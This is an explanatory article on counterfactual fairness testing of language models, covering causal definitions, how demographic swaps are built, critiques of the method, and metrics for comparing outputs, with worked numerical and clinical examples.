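# Counterfactual fairness tests for language models, and when outputs should differ between demographic groups

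## What does a counterfactual fairness test of a language model check?

A counterfactual fairness test checks for discrimination in a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text and can write or score text. The tester starts with a text that states or signals a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as sex, race, religion, age or disability. Most people think it is wrong to treat people differently because of such a characteristic without good reason. The tester changes only that attribute and runs the model on both versions of the text, which are called a counterfactual pair. If the outputs differ, the tester counts the difference as evidence of unfairness.

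Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, ran such a test on a toxicity classifier, a model that estimates how likely a comment is to be rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. The classifier was a simple neural network by today's standards, trained on Wikipedia comments that human raters had marked as toxic or not. It gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. The classifier had probably learned to treat the word "gay" itself as a sign of abuse because words like it often appeared in abusive training comments.

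The two sentences differ in one word, so that word accounts for the whole difference of 0.96 in the classifier's scores. Calling the difference unfair also assumes that the two sentences deserve the same score, which no experiment can establish. Hardly anyone would dispute that assumption here, since neither sentence insults anybody.

Newer systems have the same problem. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services often rely on identity words such as "black" to predict hate speech. According to *When to Invoke* (2026), language models have since become the main tools for judging toxicity, but their judgements are still inconsistent across demographic groups.

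Researchers used this design long before language models existed. In a correspondence study, they answer real job advertisements with invented applications and vary the applicant's name; British researchers were doing this by 1970. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent nearly 5,000 résumés to more than 1,300 advertisements in Boston and Chicago and randomly gave each résumé a very white-sounding or very African American-sounding name. Applicants with white-sounding names needed about 10 résumés to get one callback, and those with African American-sounding names needed about 15. In a much larger study, *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2021) sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large firms and found that distinctively Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage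 points. Assigning names at random rules out the possibility that employers were responding to some other difference between applicants that the researchers missed, and swapping a word in a prompt does the same for a model.

### The causal definition

The term "counterfactual fairness" comes from work on statistical prediction. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) that a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group.

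To say what would have happened, one needs a model of what causes what. A causal model in their sense consists of observable variables, unobserved background variables, and equations that fix each observable variable from its causes. Write $A$ for the protected attribute, $X$ for the other observed facts about the person, $U$ for the background variables and $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction. Let $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ be the prediction that comes out when we reach into the model, set the attribute to $a'$, and let everything downstream of it follow, while the background variables stay as they were. For a person with attribute $a$ and record $x$, the prediction is counterfactually fair if

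$$P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a)$$

whatever output $y$ and whatever other value $a'$ of the attribute we choose. What stands to the right of the bar is the same on both sides, namely the real person with the real attribute $a$ and the real record $x$. So the equation compares one person with a hypothetical version of the same person. It does not compare two people from different groups who happen to have similar records.

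Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with a car insurer who wants to predict accident rates. Aggressive drivers have more accidents, and they also like red cars. Members of a certain race like red cars too, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. The insurer can see the car and the race but not the aggression. In equations, with $Y$ for the accident rate:

$$X = \alpha A + \beta U, \qquad Y = \gamma U$$

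Here $X$ is the taste for red cars on some numerical scale and $U$ is aggression. Let $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 3$ (numbers made up for the purpose), with $A = 1$ for members of the group and $A = 0$ for everybody else. Take a driver with $A = 1$ and $X = 3$. The calculation has three steps:

1. Abduction: work out the hidden factor from the record. Since $3 = 2 \cdot 1 + U$, the driver's aggression $U$ is 1.
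2. Action: set $A$ to 0.
3. Prediction: run the equations again with the same $U$. The taste for red cars falls to $X = 0 + 1 = 1$, and the insurer's formula now receives that value.

Suppose the insurer predicts accidents from the car alone, half of all drivers belong to the group, and $U$ has a variance of 1. Ordinary regression then adds 1.5 to the predicted accident rate for every unit of $X$. Changing only our driver's race lowers $X$ from 3 to 1, so the prediction drops by 3, although the true rate, $\gamma U$, stays at 3. If the insurer also uses race, regression gives the formula $3X - 6A$, which predicts $9 - 6 = 3$ for the real driver and $3 - 0 = 3$ for the hypothetical one.

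The insurer who includes race passes the test, because the formula needs race as an input to subtract the information about race that the car carries. The insurer who leaves race out fails, even though that formula satisfies fairness through unawareness, the condition that a model's input mentions no protected attribute.

Two limits of the definition also apply to language models. It does not require accuracy, so an insurer who charges everyone the same price satisfies it. It is also only as reliable as the causal model behind it, and Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that the model's equations are in general impossible to refute, even with experimental data on every variable.

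### From people to words

Nobody has equations like these for how a person's religion shapes a comment thread. Garg and colleagues did without them by changing words instead of people. Their version needs two ingredients. The first is a function $\Phi$ that takes a text $x$ and returns a set of altered copies. The second is a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the largest difference in score that the tester is willing to overlook. A classifier $f$ is counterfactually fair if

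$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every text } x \text{ and every } x' \in \Phi(x)$$

In their experiments, $\Phi$ used a list of 50 identity terms. For each identity term in a comment, $\Phi$ made a copy of the comment with every possible substitute. They use the term "counterfactual token fairness" for fairness under this kind of substitution, where a token is a word or piece of a word as the model reads it. A comment with no identity term has no altered copies, so it is not tested.

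Language model tests drop much of the causal definition. In the insurer's model, changing the driver's race also changed the car, but when Garg and colleagues change "gay" to "straight", they keep every other word the same. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) describes the idea of individual counterfactual fairness as resting on an implicit assumption that a person's other features stay the same when the category changes. That is a strong assumption about people, but a tester can make it true of a text. The test therefore checks only how the model reacts to a word, not how it would treat the people the word describes, who might well have written something else.

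The tolerance gives a pass or a fail. To measure how far a model is from passing, Garg and colleagues average the differences. For a single text, the counterfactual gap is

$$\text{gap}(x) = \frac{1}{|\Phi(x)|} \sum_{x' \in \Phi(x)} |f(x) - f(x')|$$

where $|\Phi(x)|$ is the number of altered copies. For a whole dataset it is the average of these gaps over all texts that have at least one copy.

Their published scores are enough to work out one case by hand. The original is "Some people are gay", at 0.98, and there are three swaps:

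| Altered copy | Score | Difference from 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Some people are straight | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Some people are Jewish | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Some people are Muslim | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The gap is $(0.96 + 0.70 + 0.52)/3$, or about 0.73. It depends on which sentence is the original. With "Some people are straight" as the original and the other three as copies, the differences are 0.96, 0.26 and 0.44, and the gap is about 0.55. The average also hides the worst case. Over the short non-toxic comments in the paper's evaluation data, the classifier's gap was only 0.14, even though a single swap could move a score by 0.96. The definition with $\varepsilon$ catches that swap because it has to hold for every copy.

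A classifier's outputs are easy to compare because they are numbers. A language model's outputs are also easy to compare in a forced-choice test, where the model must pick from fixed answers, such as yes or no to a loan application. But most people use these models to write freely, and two free answers almost never match word for word. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore require the two answers to match in substance. The conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone should agree, while names and pronouns may differ. Because a language model chooses its words partly at random, they require any given kind of answer to be about as likely under one prompt as under the other. They acknowledge that no general formula extracts the substance of an open-ended answer, so in practice a person or an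 automated judge has to assess it.

### Group fairness metrics

Another way to look for unfairness, besides swapping, is to use a group fairness metric, which sorts real examples by group and compares a statistic between the groups. Two such metrics are very common. Let $\hat{Y} = 1$ mean that the model's output is yes (the comment is toxic, the applicant gets the loan) and let $Y$ be the correct answer.

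Demographic parity requires the model to say yes equally often in both groups:

$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 0) = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 1)$$

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeat two older objections to it. A lender could satisfy it by accepting the qualified applicants in one group and an equal share of unqualified ones in the other. And where the groups really do differ in how often they repay, demographic parity forbids even a perfect prediction. Their own proposal, equalized odds, compares like with like:

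$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = y) = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = y) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

For a toxicity classifier, this means it must catch the same share of toxic comments about each group and wrongly flag the same share of harmless ones. A classifier that makes no errors always meets this requirement.

Such a metric can detect when harmless statements are wrongly flagged, as in the moderation audit by Hartmann and colleagues. They gave Google's service 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them toxic, and it flagged 385. It must therefore have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless statements. This can be calculated from the toxicity labels without swapping the group mentioned.

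Garg and colleagues point out that a model can pass a swap test and completely fail a group metric, or the reverse, because group metrics are computed only on texts that exist in the data, while swap tests use texts that mostly do not. The following invented example shows both cases. The data contain four comments, two about Muslims and two about Christians. Classifiers P and Q each judge every original comment and a copy that names the other religion.

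| Comment | Correct label | P: original / swapped | Q: original / swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims ruin every thread | toxic | toxic / harmless | toxic / toxic |
| My neighbour is Muslim | harmless | harmless / toxic | harmless / harmless |
| Christians are fools | toxic | toxic / harmless | harmless / harmless |
| My dentist is Christian | harmless | harmless / toxic | toxic / toxic |

Classifier P classifies every real comment correctly, so it satisfies equalized odds, but all four of its verdicts flip when the religion changes. With toxic as 1 and harmless as 0, its counterfactual gap is 1, the largest possible. Classifier Q never changes its verdict, so its gap is 0. But it catches every toxic comment about Muslims and none about Christians, and it flags the harmless comment about a Christian but not the one about a Muslim, so it fails equalized odds as badly as a classifier can.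 Both classifiers satisfy demographic parity because each flags half of the real comments about each group.

So a model that passes one test may still fail the other. Hartmann and colleagues, who used both, explain that the tests also rest on different assumptions. Comparing error rates requires correct labels and comments that are equally hard to judge whichever group they are about. The swap test needs no labels, which saves the cost of labelling, but both halves of a pair must carry the same or a neutral meaning. Hartmann and colleagues built 34 pairs of neutral identity terms to meet that condition.

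### Should every pair get the same output?

The swap test replaces labels with the assumption that the right output is the same for both texts. If that assumption holds, the tester doesn't need to know what the right output is.

Garg and colleagues noted that this does not always hold. In their example, a good toxicity classifier should arguably score "That's so gay" higher than "That's so straight", because people on internet forums often use "gay" as an insult and do not use "straight" that way. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and warn that requiring equal scores for them can harm the more vulnerable group. In their framework, $\Phi$ can leave these pairs out, but someone has to identify them first, and Garg and colleagues expected that which pairs are asymmetric would vary with the task and the cultural sensitivities of the people it serves.

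Demir and colleagues sort pairs into three kinds, by what a correct model would do:

- An invariant pair calls for the same answer in substance. Their example is a request for cooking instructions from a Black or a white user.
- A dependent pair calls for an answer that changes with the attribute, as when the user asks for notable female or notable male filmmakers. The asymmetric counterfactuals of the toxicity research belong here.
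- An agnostic pair leaves the choice open. Someone who wants advice before a blind date may get advice that takes their sex into account or advice that ignores it, and both are acceptable.

Their dataset has 2,582 pairs, which cover Black and white people and women and men. Of these, 1,737 are invariant, 379 dependent and 466 agnostic, so about a third do not clearly call for the same answer. That is enough to make a test that treats all pairs alike unreliable. The share is weak evidence about ordinary use, because it depends on which prompts the researchers collected and on a labelling policy that they acknowledge contains contestable judgements about when demographic context should matter.

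A gap between the outputs is evidence against the model on an invariant pair, but may mean nothing on an agnostic pair. On a dependent pair, the absence of a gap is evidence against the model. For example, a model that answers both filmmaker prompts with the same list of names has a gap of zero, but at least one of its answers is wrong.

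## How are the paired texts made, and what does a swap really change?

Testers make counterfactual pairs in five main ways. They fill in a sentence template, swap words from a list, change a name, add a line that states the group, or have a language model rewrite the text. This invented clinical note will go through all five:

> A 58-year-old Black woman has had chest pain since this morning and black stools for a week. She had high blood pressure in both pregnancies. Her husband gave her an aspirin and drove her here.

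In the pairs below, a slash separates the two versions of each word that changes.

### Templates and word lists

A template is a sentence with a slot for the group. The note shrinks to something like this:

> A 58-year-old Black **woman / man** has had chest pain since this morning.

The tester controls every word and can fill the slots with thousands of combinations of age, group and complaint. But Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) point out in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* that template sentences are often unnatural and look quite different from the text a model handles in use. This one leaves out the stools, the pregnancies and the aspirin, which are most of what a doctor would want to know. A model that treats the two short sentences alike might still treat two full notes differently.

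With a word list, the tester keeps the real text and replaces every listed word with its counterpart, as Garg and colleagues did. A swap of sex gives:

> A 58-year-old Black **woman / man** has had chest pain since this morning and black stools for a week. **She / He** had high blood pressure in both pregnancies. **Her husband / His wife** gave **her / him** an aspirin and drove **her / him** here.

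The right replacement for a word can depend on grammar. "Her" becomes "his" in "her husband" but "him" in "gave her an aspirin", so a list that always replaced "her" with "his" would produce "gave his an aspirin". Demir and colleagues, who swap words in a model's answers during training, choose replacements with rules based on the neighbouring words. They acknowledge that the rules fail on some rare constructions, miss names and indirect clues, and change words about other people in the text.

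The husband is one of those other people. If the list includes "husband", the word becomes "wife" and the couple stays heterosexual. If it doesn't, the second patient is a man with a husband, so the two patients differ in sexual orientation as well as sex.

The pregnancies are a bigger problem. A trans man may have been pregnant, but a model will probably treat a man's two pregnancies as a possible mistake in the record. If it flags this, the outputs differ for a good reason. The tester could delete the sentence from both versions, but high blood pressure in pregnancy raises the risk of heart disease later, so the note would lose a fact that matters for chest pain.

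A swap of race runs into words with several senses:

> A 58-year-old **Black / white** woman has had chest pain since this morning and **black / white** stools for a week.

Swapping "black" for "white" in a medical note can change its clinical meaning. Black stools can mean bleeding in the gut, and white ones can mean a blocked bile duct, so a good model should respond differently to the two notes. A careless tester would record that difference as racial bias. The rules that Demir and colleagues use leave fixed phrases such as "Black Friday" and "white wine" unchanged. Medical text needs its own exceptions, such as "white blood cells".

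### Names

Instead of stating the patient's race, the tester can let a name signal it:

> **Emily Walsh / Lakisha Washington**, 58, has had chest pain since this morning and black stools for a week.

The rest of the note stays as it was. This looks more natural than a label, because letters and records contain names anyway.

The name has to signal the intended group, though. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, recounts how Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names for their résumé experiment. They started from birth certificates, then asked people which race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African American names, because respondents did not perceive them that way. For some groups, testers have no established list of names. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), for example, found no such list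 of non-binary first names for some racial groups and had to compile its own.

Names signal more than race. *Understanding Intrinsic Socioeconomic Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) mentions religion, nationality and age. *AgentFairBench* (2026) measured how names signal class by having several models rate the names used in its tests. The models identified the intended race every time. One model rated 93% of the Black-coded names as lower in social status, while Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, rated none of them that way. A panel of ten people rated them as lower 56% of the time. No model rated a white-coded name as lower in status. So if a model gives Lakisha Washington worse advice than Emily Walsh, it may be reacting to her presumed income.

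Class may not explain the gap, though. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cautions that a model can associate a name with high status without favouring that name in a later decision. A tester would have to vary class separately to find out.

Name swaps sometimes produce no clear gap. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran compared applications in hiring, lending and medical triage that differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The ratings in *AgentFairBench* make it less likely that a name is too faint a signal for a model to pick up.

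### An added line

The tester can also state the group outright, in a line about the patient or about the user:

> The patient is **Black / white**. A 58-year-old woman has had chest pain since this morning and black stools for a week.

Adding a line that states the person's group works with any text that contains no other clue to the group, and it leaves the rest of the text unchanged. It also avoids having to guess what a name suggests. But people seldom mention their race without a reason, so a model could reasonably treat the line as a sign that race matters to the question.

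The line also makes the test's purpose easy to guess. *Moral Safety in LLMs*, whose subtitle includes the phrase "performative compliance", therefore compares three versions of each prompt. One states the group, one hides it in a puzzle the model has to solve, and one gives only a name.

The choice of signal can even reverse the result. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) tested three models on three tasks, using several signals for each group. For each combination of model and task, it used as its reference the direction of the difference that most signals showed. Individual signals disagreed with that direction in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority may not be right, but a tester who uses only one signal runs a large risk of getting the direction of a bias wrong.

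### Rewriting by a language model

A language model can change everything that depends on the group, including things that no list anticipates. If asked to make the patient a man, it might return this as the second half of the pair:

> A 58-year-old Black man has had chest pain since this morning and black stools for a week. He has a history of high blood pressure. His wife gave him an aspirin and drove him here.

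The texts no longer contain impossible pregnancies. But a history of high blood pressure is not the same as high blood pressure during pregnancy, so the two patients now differ medically. This error is harder to spot than those made with a word list because the text reads so well.

Fryer and colleagues tried this method in 2022 with LaMDA, a Google model far behind current ones. They wanted to remove a group from a comment rather than replace it with a particular other group, so they gave LaMDA instructions such as "make this not about Muslims" and collected up to 16 rewrites of each comment. Automatic filters then compared each rewrite with the original and estimated whether the rewrite still mentioned the group.

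They compared LaMDA with three other methods on 200 harmless internet comments about Islam: deleting listed words, replacing listed words with Christian counterparts, and using Polyjuice, an older rewriting model. Three of the researchers rated the results without knowing which method had produced them. They counted a rewrite as good if it was fluent, no longer referred to Islam even indirectly, deserved the same toxicity label, and stayed reasonably close to the original in meaning.

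| Method | Fluent | No reference to Islam left | Good overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting listed words | 46.6% | 87.6% | 33.0% |
| Replacing listed words | 96.5% | 88.7% | 84.5% |
| Polyjuice | 71.2% | 15.4% | 10.5% |
| LaMDA | 95.7% | 71.1% | 62.3% |

Replacing words worked best here. Deleting them often ruined the grammar. In one comment, which complained about what an article "didn't once mention", deletion left three empty pairs of quotation marks after that phrase. Replacement can also produce nonsense, such as "Christians want to impose sharia law on the country", an example from the instructions to the raters. The sentence is grammatical but makes no sense because sharia is Islamic law.

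The word list's advantage disappeared with other groups. For comments about Jewish, transgender, and gay, lesbian or bisexual people, both methods produced good rewrites 35% to 51% of the time, though the researchers tried the list on only 20 comments per group. One reason, they suggest, is that people write "transgender athletes" but otherwise just "athletes", so a comment about "cisgender athletes" (athletes who are not transgender) is still implicitly about transgender people. A list that pairs each word with its opposite does not account for this.

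LaMDA generated replacements that no one had listed. It changed "born transgender" to "born left-handed", and it replaced an organisation of Jewish gun owners with the National Rifle Association. In one comment, it changed Muslim women and headscarves to Jewish men and yarmulkes. The switch to men makes sense because mostly men wear yarmulkes, but the two texts now differ in sex as well as religion.

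The method also affected how biased a classifier appeared. Fryer and colleagues ran the good pairs through Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier. On average, the toxicity score fell by 0.08 when Christian words replaced Muslim ones, by 0.15 with LaMDA's rewrites and by 0.17 with deletion. Part of the difference may come from which comments each method rewrote well. But replacement also compares Islam with Christianity, while deletion compares it with no religion, and the researchers suspect that the classifier treats any mention of religion as somewhat toxic.

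Demir and colleagues use language models for both writing and checking, but give the writing model much less freedom. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 first finds the main person in a prompt. If the prompt states that person's race or sex, the model swaps that wording. Otherwise it adds a minimal description. The two versions may differ only in the swapped or added words and the grammar they require. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then checks whether both versions are natural, answerable and demographically valid, and labels what a correct model should do with the pair.

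About 44% of their pairs come from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations. A model can check far more pairs than three researchers can, but it may overlook the same things as the model that wrote the pairs.

### Can race or sex change while everything else stays the same?

All five methods aim to change the group and keep a text's other features the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this is a mistake, because the group partly consists of those other features. They criticise causal models like the car insurer's, in which race is one variable and its effects are separate variables. Such models assume modularity, meaning that one can change any link between variables without changing the other links.

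Their first example is religion. Sunday Mass, the authority of the pope and belief in the resurrection make up Catholicism, just as hydrogen and oxygen make up a water molecule. A causal diagram with arrows from "Catholic" to each of these wrongly implies that being Catholic is a separate thing that causes them. If all Catholics gave up Sunday Mass and went to a Saturday service at a temple instead, the word "Catholic" would no longer mean what it means now.

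Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think sex is similar. A well-known study from the 1970s found that the University of California, Berkeley, had admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate programmes and 35% of the women. The gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. The standard causal analysis treats the choice of department as an effect of sex and holds it fixed to isolate the direct effect of sex. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that people's association of mathematics with men is part of what sex is as a social category.

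To support this, they imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. That would be irrational and unkind, but it would not be the kind of discrimination that worries us about sex, because earlobes make no difference to anything else in a person's life. Sex is a protected attribute because it makes so much difference elsewhere. If we take all of that away to isolate sex, we are left with a trait like earlobes and no special reason to care about it.

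Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, makes a related argument about paired tests with job applicants. If a Black and a white applicant both list a high school diploma, an employer may not value the two diplomas equally, because segregation and neglect have made schools in Black neighbourhoods worse on average. The tester could choose a mostly white school for both, choose a racially mixed one, or add a test score, but each of these also has a racial meaning. In a clinical note, "asks for stronger painkillers" might similarly suggest severe pain in one patient and addiction in another.

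A paired test changes a text and leaves the person alone. In résumé experiments, Weinberger explains, the tester changes a signal of race, such as the name, to what it would probably have been if the applicant had been of another race. Weinberger compares this to the art market, where nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a seller can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The experiment shows that authenticity affects the price, even though its value is a social convention. Similarly, résumé experiments can test for an effect of race even if race is a social construction.

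This reply is especially strong for language models. An employer may know things about an applicant that the researcher doesn't, but a model in a test typically has no information about the patient beyond the prompt, and the tester controls the whole prompt. If the outputs differ by more than chance, the changed words caused the difference.

In a later article, *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) ask what a signal of race makes people believe. They imagine a society that believes in witches, where a researcher shows people a woman moving her lips and waving a stick, sometimes with a pointy hat and warts and sometimes without. People shown the hat and warts see a witch casting a spell, while the others see a woman talking to herself with a branch in her hand. More than one belief therefore differs between the two scenes, though the researcher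 may think only one does. Real experiments suggest the same. In one that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite, people were more likely to regard a push as violent when a Black person did it than when a white person did.

The two sides therefore disagree about how to treat names that signal class. Weinberger asks for a convincing argument that the names in a test differ only in what they reveal about race. The status ratings in *AgentFairBench* make that argument hard to provide. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann regard beliefs about income as part of perceiving someone as Black. On their view, a tester who uses only high-status Black names removes part of the effect of race. There may be good reasons to do so, but they are moral reasons about which beliefs a decision-maker may act on, and the tester should state them.

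Weinberger concedes that what counts as a signal of race is partly a sociological and moral question. He discusses a similar problem with sex, in which an employer fires a man for being married to a man. The man lost his job because of his sex if we compare him with a woman married to a man, but because of his sexual orientation if we compare him with a woman married to a woman. Facts about the man don't determine which comparison to make. A tester deciding what to do with "husband" in the clinical note has the same problem.

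Both sides accept that paired tests can provide evidence of discrimination. Kohler-Hausmann thinks résumé experiments persuade people because almost everyone already agrees that the two applicants deserve the same treatment. Where people disagree about that, the same kind of experiment does little to settle whether there was discrimination. Suppose a man and a woman with identical résumés apply for jobs wearing identical skirts, and the man gets fewer offers. Whether that is discrimination depends on what one thinks employers are entitled to expect people to wear.

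Given this reply, the tester can still claim that the changed words caused the difference, but must also argue that those words should not have caused one.

### Checking a pair before use

Testers can avoid some of these problems by first reading each version on its own and asking whether a doctor would believe it. The man with two pregnancies fails this check, and a filter that discards improbable text might catch that example too. The woman with white stools passes, so testers should also compare the two versions to check that the medical facts are the same.

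The swap also has to be complete. One way to check is to have a person or another model guess the group with the swapped words hidden. In the clinical note, the pregnancies would reveal the patient's sex. Subtler clues are common. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites research in which nine models inferred applicants' demographic identity from the prose of résumés that had no identifying details. Automatic checks can miss such clues. Fryer and colleagues used a classifier to screen LaMDA's rewrites for references to Islam, but human raters judged only 71.1% of the rewrites that passed to be free of them.

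Finally, the tester needs a control edit, a change of similar size that is unrelated to demographics. Any change to a prompt can affect the output, so a gap between two versions may have little to do with race. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) inserted "White", "Black" or "standing" at the same place in the same texts and measured how five models' F1 scores, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, changed on a selection task. On average, F1 rose by 0.102 with "Black" and by 0.025 with "White", and fell by 0.008 with "standing". Inserting a word therefore doesn't by itself explain the effect of "Black", although a single control word is a weak basis for comparison.

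A suitable control for a test that swaps names is a second name from the same group. If replacing "Emily Walsh" with another white-sounding name changes the advice as much as replacing it with "Lakisha Washington" does, the test has shown that the model is sensitive to names but has not yet provided evidence that it is sensitive to race.

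## How is the difference between two outputs measured?

How to compare two outputs depends on their form. Free text is the hardest to compare because two replies can differ in wording, tone or advice, and most measures detect only one of these.

### Scores and yes/no decisions

For scores, the tester subtracts one from the other, as in the counterfactual gap. For yes/no answers, the tester can count how often the answer flips when the group changes. Before a language model writes "yes", however, it assigns a probability to every possible next word. Changing the group can move the probability of "yes" a long way without flipping the answer, and a flip count misses that shift.

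*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) used these probabilities to test Claude 2.0, an early model from Anthropic. A language model wrote 96 templates for decisions about a person, such as whether to grant a loan, a visa or parole. The researchers kept the 70 that were sound and in which "yes" was clearly the better outcome for that person. They filled each template with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races. The resulting dataset, DiscrimEval, has 9 × 3 × 5 × 70 = 9,450 prompts.

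Let $p$ be the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Tamkin and colleagues convert it to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which are 0 when both answers are equally likely. A group's discrimination score is its average log-odds minus those of a baseline, a 60-year-old white man:

$$\text{score} = \text{mean}\left[\ln\frac{p_{\text{group}}}{1-p_{\text{group}}}\right] - \text{mean}\left[\ln\frac{p_{\text{baseline}}}{1-p_{\text{baseline}}}\right]$$

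The scores come from a regression that allows for differences between the 70 decisions, but simple subtraction gave very similar results. A score of +1.0 means that if the baseline applicant has a 50% chance of a yes, the other applicant has a 73% chance.

Log-odds give more weight to changes near 0 and 1. Both rows of this invented example show a rise of ten percentage points:

| Baseline applicant | Other applicant | Difference in log-odds |
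|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 0.89 | 0.99 | 2.50 |

In the second row, the risk of refusal falls from 11% to 1%, which matters a great deal if the model samples its answers according to these probabilities. If a bank always takes the more likely answer, though, the decision stays the same in the second row and changes from refusal to approval in the first. A tester should therefore report the probabilities along with the score.

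Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people over the baseline, and disfavoured people over 60. The effects of race were smaller when a name signalled it. Stating in the prompt that discrimination is illegal greatly reduced the differences.

The discrimination score can be positive or negative, so opposite effects can cancel. A model that favours women for loans and men for visas could score zero for gender overall. The counterfactual gap avoids this by ignoring the direction of each difference, but it therefore also counts random fluctuations.

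### Tone and wording

Results from forced-choice tests do not always carry over to free text, so testers also need ways to measure differences in free text. One approach is to rate its tone. In *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the opening "My friend is a baker, and we" and collected 1,000 continuations. They did the same for an accountant. They then scored each continuation from 0 to 1 with a sentiment classifier, a program that rates how positive a text is. Occupation isn't a protected attribute, but they used the same method for names and countries.

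Let $S$ and $S'$ be the scores of random continuations of the two prompts. The measure is the Wasserstein-1 distance between their distributions:

$$W_1 = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim U[0,1]} \left| P(S > \tau) - P(S' > \tau) \right|$$

For each cut-off $\tau$ between 0 and 1, the two prompts may differ in the share of their continuations that score above $\tau$. The distance is the average of this difference over all cut-offs. If both prompts have the same number of continuations, sorting both lists of scores and averaging the differences between matching positions gives the same result. For example, the lists 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3, 0.5, 1.0 differ by 0.1, 0 and 0.2, so the distance is 0.1. For the baker and the accountant, the distance was 0.13, and the texts about the baker were more positive.

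This measure catches some differences that a comparison of averages would miss, such as when a model is neutral about one group but alternates between praise and hostility for another. However, its results depend on the classifier. Huang and colleagues tried three classifiers, whose scores correlated with human ratings of 100 sentences at 0.67 to 0.79 (1 would be a perfect correlation). The measure also ignores content, so a model that advises women to become nurses and men to become doctors in equally positive terms has a distance of zero.

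Other measures compare the wording. Bouchard (2024), in *An Actionable Framework for Assessing Bias and Fairness*, adapts three of them to counterfactual pairs and adds a guide to choosing metrics. LangFair, a software toolkit from the American health company CVS Health, computes them:

- ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If that series has $L$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$ words, Bouchard's formula simplifies to $2L/(m+n)$.
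- BLEU finds what share of the runs of one, two, three and four words in one text also occur in the other. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the first text is shorter. LangFair does this in both directions and keeps the lower value.
- Cosine similarity uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If $v'$ and $v''$ are the two lists, the similarity is $\frac{v' \cdot v''}{\|v'\| \|v''\|}$.

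All three are 1 for identical texts.

Pronouns distort ROUGE-L and BLEU. Bouchard's example is the pair "then he drove his car to work" and "then she drove her car to work". Five of the seven words match, so ROUGE-L is 5/7, or 0.71. BLEU is 0 because every run of four words contains a pronoun. LangFair therefore masks such words by default, replacing them with the same placeholder in both texts, which raises both scores to 1. But masking can also remove a real difference. "This drug is unsafe for women" and "This drug is unsafe for men" become identical if the mask covers the last word.

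Even with masking, similar wording is a poor guide to similar advice. Take the patient from the clinical note, who has chest pain and black stools and has already had an aspirin. The following invented replies each have 18 words:

| Reply | Text | ROUGE-L with A | BLEU with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Call an ambulance now, unlock the front door, sit down and take no more aspirin while you wait. | 1 | 1 |
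| B | Dial 911 immediately, leave your door open, rest in a chair and avoid further aspirin until help arrives. | 0.17 | 0 |
| C | Call an ambulance now, unlock the front door, sit down and take some more aspirin while you wait. | 0.94 | 0.84 |

Reply B gives the same advice as A but shares only the words "door", "and" and "aspirin" with it. Reply C differs from A in one word, but that difference could be dangerous, because black stools can mean bleeding, which aspirin makes worse. In a 300-word reply, the same one-word change would leave ROUGE-L at 0.997.

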